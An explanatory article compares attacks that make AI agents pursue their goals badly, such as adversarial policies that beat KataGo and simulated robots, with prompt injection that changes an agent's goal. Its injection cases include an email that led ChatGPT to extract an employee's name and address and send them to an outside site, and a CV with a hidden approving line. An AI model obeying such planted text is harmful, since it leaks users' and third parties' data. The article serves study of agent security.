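# Competence-degrading exploits and goal-altering persuasion of AI agents

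## Skill, goals and two ways to attack an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to pursue an objective. An attacker can make the agent pursue its objective badly, or persuade it to pursue a different one. Researchers have documented the first kind of attack mostly in programs that learned to play games, and the second mostly in assistants that run on language models.

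Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture any group they completely surround. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human professional, loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how that opponent was trained. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a near-certain win until shortly before the capture.

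The other case is an attack on ChatGPT through email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the email, which outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. A user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. The malicious email looked like a routine follow-up on a restructuring, but among its ordinary items was a claim that the assistant was authorized to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site as a compliance step. The attack often worked in testing.

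KataGo kept choosing moves for their chance of winning, but it chose badly. The assistant competently carried out a task its user had never given it, finding the data and sending it where the message directed. Much of the difference comes from where each system gets its objective.

### An objective set in training

KataGo learned by reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* as learning which action to take in each situation to maximize a numerical reward. No teacher labels the right action, so the learner has to try actions to find out which ones yield the most reward.

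The process runs in steps. The agent observes a state, for instance the position on the board, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a reward. For a game that ends after n steps, the quantity the agent learns to maximise is in the simplest case the sum of the rewards:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the natural rewards for chess or checkers as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. It warns against rewarding the agent for capturing pieces, because the agent might then find ways to capture pieces while losing the game. Developers use the reward to specify what they want done and leave the agent to discover how to do it.

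An agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Since the reward in a board game comes only at the end, the agent also needs to estimate how well it is doing during the game. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, points out that the environment supplies rewards directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience, which is much harder. An agent can therefore have the right objective and still choose terribly if its estimates are wrong in the positions that matter.

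KataGo makes its estimates with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs probabilities for the next move and the chance of winning, and the program combines these with a search through possible continuations. In training, KataGo played against itself repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to bring the move probabilities closer to what the search had chosen and the predicted chances of winning closer to how the games had ended.

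After training, developers commonly deploy such a system with frozen weights, so nothing it meets in use changes the network. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies*, a study of attacks on simulated robots, that validating a model and then freezing it is standard practice in safety-critical systems, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But a frozen policy learns nothing from a defeat, so the same attack can beat it again in the next game.

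Freezing also puts the objective out of an opponent's reach. KataGo's opponent can place a stone or pass, and no arrangement of stones amounts to a proposal that KataGo should aim to lose. The reward did its work during training. In a match it has no further part to play, so there is nothing for the opponent to tamper with. (Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent too: it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.)

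However, the objective that an agent learns from a reward in training, and that freezing preserves, may only resemble the one its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, handling the obstacles as capably as before. They call the reward the intended objective and what the agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective.

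### An objective that arrives as text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. Software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model as text. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal agents are starting to browse, shop, book travel and manage schedules for their users, and cites services from Visa and Mastercard that aim to let agents make payments.

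The weights of these models also normally stay frozen in use. Training gives a model general habits, such as following instructions and refusing some of them, but its specific task comes from the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next action. The same model can therefore summarise contracts for one customer and book flights for another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant with a typical context. The context begins with a system prompt (standing instructions, which here say when the assistant may act) and a tool for sending email. The user's request comes next, followed by the incoming email. So the people who set up the assistant, its user and a stranger each wrote part of the text that determines what it does next.

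Developers do mark where each passage comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives everything as a single stream of tokens, which special tags divide into roles: system, user, the model's own output, and results from tools. System instructions are meant to outrank the user's, and the model is meant to treat material from tools, which includes web pages and emails, as information and never as instructions. But the model has to learn this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism inside it guarantees that a low-ranking passage will have no more influence than its rank allows.

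Prompt injection is text from a third party, placed in what an agent reads, that gets the agent to do something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system for scoring CVs, in which a candidate hides a line addressed to the system and gets the CV approved. The post contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can send a database engine the command and the data separately, and the engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, commands and data alike.

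An agent cannot simply shut out a stranger's text, because it may need the information in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should take it into account, but a defence that blocked all influence from outside text would make the agent ignore it. A forged approval would arrive in the same form and by the same route as a real one. KataGo, by comparison, needs only its opponent's moves.

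### What each attack changes

A competence-degrading exploit is an attack that makes the agent under attack (the victim) pursue its objective badly without changing the objective. Goal-altering persuasion is an attack that uses claims, reasons or social pressure to change what the victim believes it is supposed to do.

"Objective" has two meanings in these definitions. The assigned goal is the objective that the agent's developer, operator or user gave it, and the operative goal is the objective that best explains what the agent does. The two are the same when an agent works as intended. They remain the same after a successful competence-degrading exploit, but the agent falls short of the goal. Successful persuasion makes the operative goal differ from the assigned one, and the agent may pursue the operative goal very well.

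Goal drift is a growing departure from the assigned goal over a long task, and it can happen without an attacker. Research on drift uses much the same standard. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures departure from an "instruction-specified goal", and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measures departure from an "original objective".

The assigned goal can usually be looked up. The operative goal is an inference from behaviour, and it commits nobody to a view about the agent's inner life: *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) notes that its own definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues put the inference in terms of probability. Let τ be the record of what an agent encountered and did, and R a candidate objective. Then

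η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is how plausible the objective was before anyone watched the agent, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that objective would be to produce that record. The operative goal is the candidate that scores highest. An agent that is after coins is unlikely to run straight past the coin to the end of the level, but an agent that is heading right is quite likely to. Often more than one candidate fits the record. The same run would also fit an agent heading for the tall wall where the level ends, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

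The same distinction appears in research on failures that happen without an attacker. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. It separates the two because a system that models the world better should make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but if its goal is wrong, it may just pursue that goal more effectively. This seems to apply to attacks too. A more capable email assistant, once convinced, would hand over the data more reliably, although it might also be harder to convince.

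Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal failures might be more dangerous than competence failures, since an agent with the wrong goal can use all its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents. But their comparison covers failures that nobody arranges. If an attacker can trigger incompetence at a chosen moment, the resulting harm is not quite accidental.

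Neither definition is limited to games or language. If someone plants confusing figures in a folder of documents and a language-model agent then adds up its user's accounts wrongly, the agent has suffered a competence-degrading exploit. A game agent that takes its objective as an input during play could in principle have that objective changed. The attacker's technique also doesn't determine which kind of attack has occurred. Prompt injection puts text into the agent's context, and that text may mislead the agent about what its task is or only make it do the task badly. He and colleagues limit their attacker to sending messages, with no power to alter the system prompt or tool outputs, so every harmful transfer or disclosure has to result from the agent's own decision. That decision can still be either a mistake made while working for the user or an action toward a new goal.

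### False beliefs

The two opening cases are hard to sort because both involve a false belief, if "belief" means only an estimate or an accepted claim on which the agent's choices depend. KataGo's forecast of the game was wrong. The email assistant acted on a false claim about what its task included, and submitting the data would have been right if the claim had been true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a great many seemingly unrelated attacks work this way, by supplying a false statement that would make the action appropriate if it were true. On that description, the assistant never stopped serving its user and was only misinformed about what that involved.

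A simplified picture of choice helps here. Suppose that an agent picks the action a with the highest expected score according to its goal g, given its beliefs b:

a = argmax E[ score of a under g | b ]

KataGo's weights fix its goal g, so an opponent can only influence its beliefs b. A language-model agent has to infer g from its context, so its understanding of its task is one of its beliefs. Langosco and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning allows a formal separation between capabilities and goals, which roughly correspond to understanding the environment and to the reward function. They add that this separation is difficult in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. It is also difficult for an agent that gets its task in prose.

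One workable rule is to classify an attack by what the agent's false belief is about. Suppose an assistant's job is to pay genuine invoices, and a forger sends it a convincing fake, which it pays. Its mistake is about the world. The goal of paying genuine invoices still explains its behaviour best, so this is a competence-degrading exploit, even though it worked by deception. If a message instead convinces the assistant that its duties include sending the customer list to a nonexistent auditor, the mistake is about its assignment. This is goal-altering persuasion, because paying invoices no longer explains what the assistant is doing.

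The email in the OpenAI case made claims of both sorts, one about the destination (a compliance system) and one about the assistant's authority. It belongs with persuasion, because the claim of authority led the assistant to treat an employee's address as something to send. A reasonable objection is that this classification depends on how the assigned goal is worded. If the goal is "handle my email as I would want", every successful deception is a failure to pursue it well, but if it is "report on today's emails about new employees", sending anything to anyone is already a different goal. A record of one attack will often fit both descriptions, so an experimenter has to intervene to choose between them, for instance by correcting the false belief and checking whether the behaviour reverts.

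## How an adversarial policy makes a simulated robot fail

The software that runs a simulation controls both how the robots move and what each one observes, so an experimenter can intervene very precisely. Gleave and colleagues used this precision to study an attack in which one simulated robot makes another fall over without touching it. The attacking robot follows an adversarial policy, a way of acting trained to make one particular victim fail through ordinary moves in a shared environment. The study came out in 2019 and appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2020. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), which extends the attack to teams of agents, credits Gleave's group with introducing the idea in two-player games.

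### Altered inputs and ordinary moves

Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents mostly altered the victim's inputs directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. They calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would do more to turn the network away from its preferred action, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. In many cases a change of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase a change that small. When they changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, the best change in one frame of Pong was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

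This attacker must be able to write to the victim's input, and few real attackers can. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that other drivers can influence what an autonomous car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. He told the podcast host Filan (2020) that someone who did control a robot's sensors would have much easier ways of breaking it.

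Gleave and his co-authors therefore gave their attacker control of only the opponent. The opponent's movements change what the victim observes, but only in ways that the simulation's physics allows. For example, the opponent's limbs cannot pass through each other, and its joints bend only so far.

### Turning two players into one

The contest is a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends only on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. The transition function T(s, a, b) gives the probability of each next state s′, and R(s, a, b, s′) is the adversary's reward for that transition. The victim has its own reward function. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so an adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's.

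The victim's weights are frozen, so in a given state s its policy πᵥ gives each action b the same probability however often the adversary plays. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment, with new transition and reward functions:

Tᵥ(s, a) = T(s, a, b)

Rᵥ(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′)

In both lines πᵥ supplies b, and the subscript v is a reminder that the victim is built in. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write out the probability of reaching s′ as a sum over everything the victim might do:

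P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πᵥ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The adversary's action affects the victim one step later. It changes the position of the adversary's limbs, which is part of the next state, and the victim's policy πᵥ responds to that position.

What remains is a decision problem for a single player, which is the kind of problem that reinforcement learning solves. The adversary needs a policy π that maximises the expected value of

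Rᵥ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γRᵥ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²Rᵥ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The small numbers are timesteps. At each timestep, π chooses the adversary's action and Tᵥ determines the next state. The discount γ, which the experimenters set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. They gave the adversary a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie, so only one term of the sum is nonzero.

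Even an attacker who knows the game's physics perfectly doesn't know Tᵥ, because the victim's policy is hidden. The adversary therefore has to learn by playing, which requires unlimited matches against the victim but no access to its weights. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victim, because if someone could keep playing him at chess and give him amnesia after every game, they would probably find a move to which he reliably did something incredibly stupid.

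### Winning from the floor

A team at OpenAI had trained the victims by self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary from random behaviour for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

Self-play should make a victim hard to exploit, because throughout training it faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. In theory, self-play approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. If a victim in a zero-sum game played its equilibrium policy, no adversary could exploit it.

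The experiment used four games. In Kick and Defend, a soccer penalty shootout between two humanoid robots, the victim was the kicker and the adversary the goalie. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim had to run past a blocker to a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids competed in a round arena, and a player won by staying on its feet after the other had fallen. Sumo Ants was the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot observed its own joints in detail and the positions of its opponent's joints.

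The adversary in You Shall Not Pass lies on the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker trained by self-play. The adversarial goalie also falls down and does not try to block the ball, yet the kicker fails to score or even falls over.

Goalies and blockers win by default when the other player fails, which probably made these roles easier to attack from. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then get up and score. Gleave suspected that such a policy exists but would be much harder to train.

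The results in sumo were weaker. The adversary would lose at once if it fell over, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than the best normal opponents did. The experimenters had also changed the rules to count a fall before any contact as a loss. The original game counted it as a tie, so without that change an adversary could not have won by confusing its victim from a distance.

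Another caveat is that the 86% comes from the best of five adversaries. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran the same method on the same game from eight starting points and got an average only slightly above 50%, about what a normal blocker achieves. An attacker can keep only the best adversary, so the higher figure still shows how vulnerable this runner is, but any single training run may produce a much less effective adversary.

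### Hiding the adversary from its victim

An opponent lying on the ground might win simply by being in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues created a "masked" version of the victim. They kept its weights the same but fixed its input for the opponent's position at a value typical of the start of a match. The masked runner therefore acted as if its opponent were still standing at its starting position. The researchers then tested it against the same adversary and against the normal blocker.

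| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of matches against the adversary. Only the runner's information about its opponent differed between the two conditions, since the bodies, the physics and the adversary's policy stayed the same. The adversary must therefore have been winning through that information rather than by obstruction, because hiding an obstructing opponent would have made it harder to avoid. The result also shows that the runner could still run and was still heading for the line, which makes this a clear case of a competence-degrading exploit.

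A later repetition supports this explanation for only some of the games. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained adversaries by Gleave's method and blinded the victims by setting the opponent's position to zero. The share of matches that the victim won or tied rose from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. Confusion at a distance therefore seems to explain much less in sumo, although zeros may be a stranger input than the typical starting position used in the original test.

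The results in the table also form a cycle. The adversary usually beats the normal runner, which beats the normal blocker slightly more often than not. The normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner nearly always beats the adversary. Game theorists call this non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is surprising because the human versions of these games seem close to transitive, in that a player who beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too.

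Self-play relies on something like transitivity, meaning that an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent should also get stronger against earlier ones. If policies beat one another in a cycle, training may just move the agent around that cycle. Gleave told Filan that his group had also taken the normal opponents, which already won many matches, and kept training them against the fixed victim. They improved no further, although adversaries that started from random behaviour did find the victim's weakness. The victim and its usual opponent had apparently settled into a local equilibrium, where neither could gain from small changes even though a very different policy would easily beat the victim.

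Masking also shows that extra information can hurt an agent. The runner had learned to rely on its opponent's position, which helped it against normal blockers but let the adversary mislead it. An extra observation never harms an ideal reasoner on average, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

### Why these positions and not others

Unfamiliar conditions alone rarely made the victims fail, but the adversary's training found particular positions that did. Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against one opponent that moved at random and a lifeless one that exerted no control over its joints. These opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of matches in Kick and Defend, but fewer than 1% in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, even though the random opponent looks rather like the adversary to a human viewer. The victims had also coped well when OpenAI's researchers pushed them with random forces.

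The experimenters also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, which are the outputs of their internal units, for 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from matches with one normal opponent, then estimated how probable the activations from other matches were. The victims' activations were least probable against the adversary. They were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations can't be enough to cause the failure.

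Gleave told Filan his best guess was that the adversary exploits a habit that is useful against normal opponents. A kicker might learn that the way a goalie faces predicts where it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. An adversary could then twist its body far beyond anything a normal goalie would do, and the kicker would adjust so much that it loses its balance.

If that is right, a victim that observes more of its opponent's body should be easier to attack. The sumo results fit this prediction. The victim observes 24 numbers describing a humanoid opponent's joints but only 15 for an ant, and the adversaries did much worse against ants. But ants are also harder to knock off balance because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. Filan suggested matching an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim to separate the two explanations, but Gleave's group had not run that match.

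### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner for another 20 million timesteps, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When they trained it against both opponents, the runner resisted the adversary equally well and kept more of its ordinary skill, although the normal blocker now won 57% of matches. This decline in ordinary play suggests that the original runner had used features of its opponent's position that were helpful in normal matches but easy to manipulate.

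They then attacked the retrained runners by the same method and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one. The new adversaries lie on the ground and trip the runner, so they win by physical contact, which is much closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust, and recommends repeating the procedure. The runner had become harder to confuse from a distance, but it still lost most of its matches to the new adversaries.

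### Stronger versions of the attack

Later researchers mostly tried to make the adversary's training more effective. Wu and colleagues estimated how much attention the victim was paying to the adversary at each moment, and rewarded the adversary for changing the victim's action when attention was high. Their adversary's average win rate in You Shall Not Pass was about 60%, and it reached 50% after 11 million timesteps, compared with 20 million for Gleave's method. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* points out, however, that a large change in the victim's action isn't necessarily bad for the victim. Bui and colleagues added a network that learns to imitate the victim and predicts its moves in situations the adversary has not yet explored, and they report higher rates of wins and ties in all four robot games.

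Guo and colleagues dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player earns rewards along the way, so an adversary can increase its own without harming its opponent. They trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its expected reward and the victim's, which requires the attacker to know the victim's rewards. Their adversary won 98% of matches, compared with 31% for Gleave's method. In Sumo Ants, they kept the rule that a fall without contact is a tie, and their adversary learned to avoid defeat by jumping out of the arena, which worked in about 88% of matches. Blinding the victim made no difference, because the adversary was exploiting the rules of the game and didn't need to mislead the victim.

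It is harder to establish why a team fails. If a cooperative team fails after an attacker takes over one member, that member may have misled the others, or the team may just have lost a useful member. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making a single member act at random could severely raise a team's failure rate.

None of the robots in Gleave's experiments planned ahead. In 2020 he told Filan that he expected an agent that searches through future moves to be much harder to attack, because the adversary would have to keep fooling it even after it had examined the consequences of a stupid action. However, KataGo, which does search ahead, also lost to an adversarial policy.

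## How a weak opponent beats a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their first adversary, released in 2022, won only when KataGo searched very little. A later one, added before the paper's formal publication in 2023, won most of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

### How KataGo chooses a move

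KataGo's network has a policy head, which outputs move probabilities, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional when it uses the policy head alone.

Normally KataGo also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and its search visits are the number of positions it examines before it moves. Each addition starts from the current board and follows a path through the tree to a position that the search has not yet examined, which the value head then evaluates. At KataGo's own turns, the path takes the move c with the highest

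V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the estimated chance of winning, averaged over the positions examined after c, and P(c) is the policy head's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined so far from this point in the tree, n(c) is how many of them came after c, and α is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy head gives high probability and gradually concentrates on moves with high V. At the opponent's turns, KataGo uses the same network and assumes the opponent wants V to be low. When the visits run out, it usually plays the move it has examined most.

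The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with little more than 128 visits. But the values in its search tree all come from the value head, except where a path reaches the end of the game. If the value head misjudges a whole class of positions, search can correct the error only if it looks far enough ahead to see the consequences.

### Training against a frozen copy

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights, partly so that it would search for weaknesses and not just become a stronger Go player.

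Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own training procedure with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from positions where it was its turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In self-play, it is reasonable to assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way, but this assumption would make the adversary mispredict its victim, so they also changed the search. At the victim's turns, the adversary's search runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from the policy head's probabilities. At its own turns, it uses the formula above, with minor changes to which positions it counts.

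This adversarial tree search models KataGo closely when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when KataGo does search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search. The researchers mostly used the less accurate version because it needs less computation.

A random player loses practically every game against KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on whenever it won more than half its games. For the later adversary, the researchers then increased the strongest network's search, up to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each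 increase.

### Passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for computer Go, players score their own stones and the empty areas that only their stones border. An enemy stone left inside an area can prevent a player from scoring it, even if the opponent could never have saved that stone.

The first adversary takes a small corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it otherwise leaves to KataGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. But KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the territory it hasn't secured.

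This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. In another 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. A little search largely stopped the attack. When KataGo had 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and with 32 or more the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all.

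Go players objected that the trick depends on how computers keep score. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, and by that count KataGo had won. A commenter in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* added that KataGo had trained on modified computer rules, which don't require players to capture dead stones in their own territory.

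Wang and colleagues reply that their games used those modified rules, which KataGo was configured to use and had trained on at least as often as any other set. KataGo's network also receives the rules in force as an input. The modification removes enemy stones only from within groups that the opponent could not capture even if the groups' owner passed on every turn, and KataGo had not made its territory that secure. The researchers had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass as a human would.

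That reply shows that KataGo made a mistake, but the Go players are still right that the mistake would not matter in an ordinary game against a person. Their objection could also be read as a claim about KataGo's goal. KataGo may have learned to win by something like the way humans count the score and kept pursuing that under other rules, but even then the opponent did not give it that goal.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves lay inside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so passing had caused the defeats. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength, since the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program in the same way. It wins by capturing stones, which leaves no room for a dispute over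 scoring.

### Capturing the ring

The liberties of a group of stones are the empty points next to it, and an opponent captures the group by filling them all. The adversary fills the liberties of KataGo's ring while KataGo plays elsewhere.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. White's opening moves are poor. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90%, and a human in its position in a serious match would also have a large advantage.

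At move 20, White starts to build a small square group that is dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere, White plays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves unanswered.

From move 74, White uses its apparently dead stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have formed an isolated group that loops around and connects to itself. Until White's move 189, KataGo could still save the group and win by a huge margin. A person who had played for a few months might find one of the saving moves. After move 189, the group cannot escape and KataGo has no chance of recovering, though the game continues for another 109 moves.

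The adversary learned this method gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. From about 270 million steps it mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. By the end of training, it had learned to set traps that closed several moves before the capture, which made them harder for a search to detect.

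### How far search protects KataGo

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move. These are its results against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits it won 95.7% of 1,052 games, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. The last two rows represent 41 and 36 wins, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though both win rates are clearly below 97.3%. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran KataGo's search on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a program at a given number of visits. But ten million visits per move is far more than anyone uses in practice, and takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

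Gleave was right that search makes an agent harder to exploit, but no practical amount of search made KataGo safe. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. The finished adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps were harder to detect. In games that KataGo lost to it with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against the earlier version. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

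Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a much larger share than the robot attacks needed. But a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went into running KataGo's search, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

### An attacker that beginners can beat

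An opponent trained on that budget might simply have become better at Go than KataGo, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack. So they looked for non-transitive results, like those Gleave's group had found in its robot games. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time, according to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records.

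The team then let the public play against the ring-building adversary on a Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. These tests were limited because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

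An early, much weaker version of KataGo was harder for the finished adversary to beat than the strongest one. Pelrine attributes this to the weak version's habit of making unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do. These moves lose points in normal games, but against the adversary some of them happen to save the threatened group. The weak version probably does not recognise the trap any better than the strongest one does.

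### Evidence that KataGo was still trying to win

KataGo's weights stayed frozen, so the adversary could not have altered its training objective. That alone doesn't show whether KataGo was still playing to win in these games. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture, though in some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. KataGo chooses moves by this estimate, so it was choosing moves that it rated as winning even when they lost the game.

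The ten positions with extra search are better evidence because they involve an intervention. More search improves KataGo's skill but leaves its weights and its rule for choosing moves unchanged. If KataGo had been pursuing something other than a win, we would not expect extra search to lead it to winning moves. Extra search did so in eight of the ten positions, which fits a competence-degrading exploit.

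### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, found that the error often disappears if he edits a position to break the ring, even when the group inside it remains surrounded. He proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, and the network has to count a large group's liberties step by step.

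If a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one more to the north, it can pass a count of four to its western neighbour. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way round and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

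The post's author doubted that this was the whole explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supported his view, because it handles interior liberties correctly except when there is a large ring.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score and left the best move and the safety of every group the same. At layer 26, a few of the network's 256 channels (sets of activations with one number for each point on the board) differed greatly between the two positions. They saw no comparable pattern in earlier layers. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version that its developers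 later trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, these channels no longer stood out.

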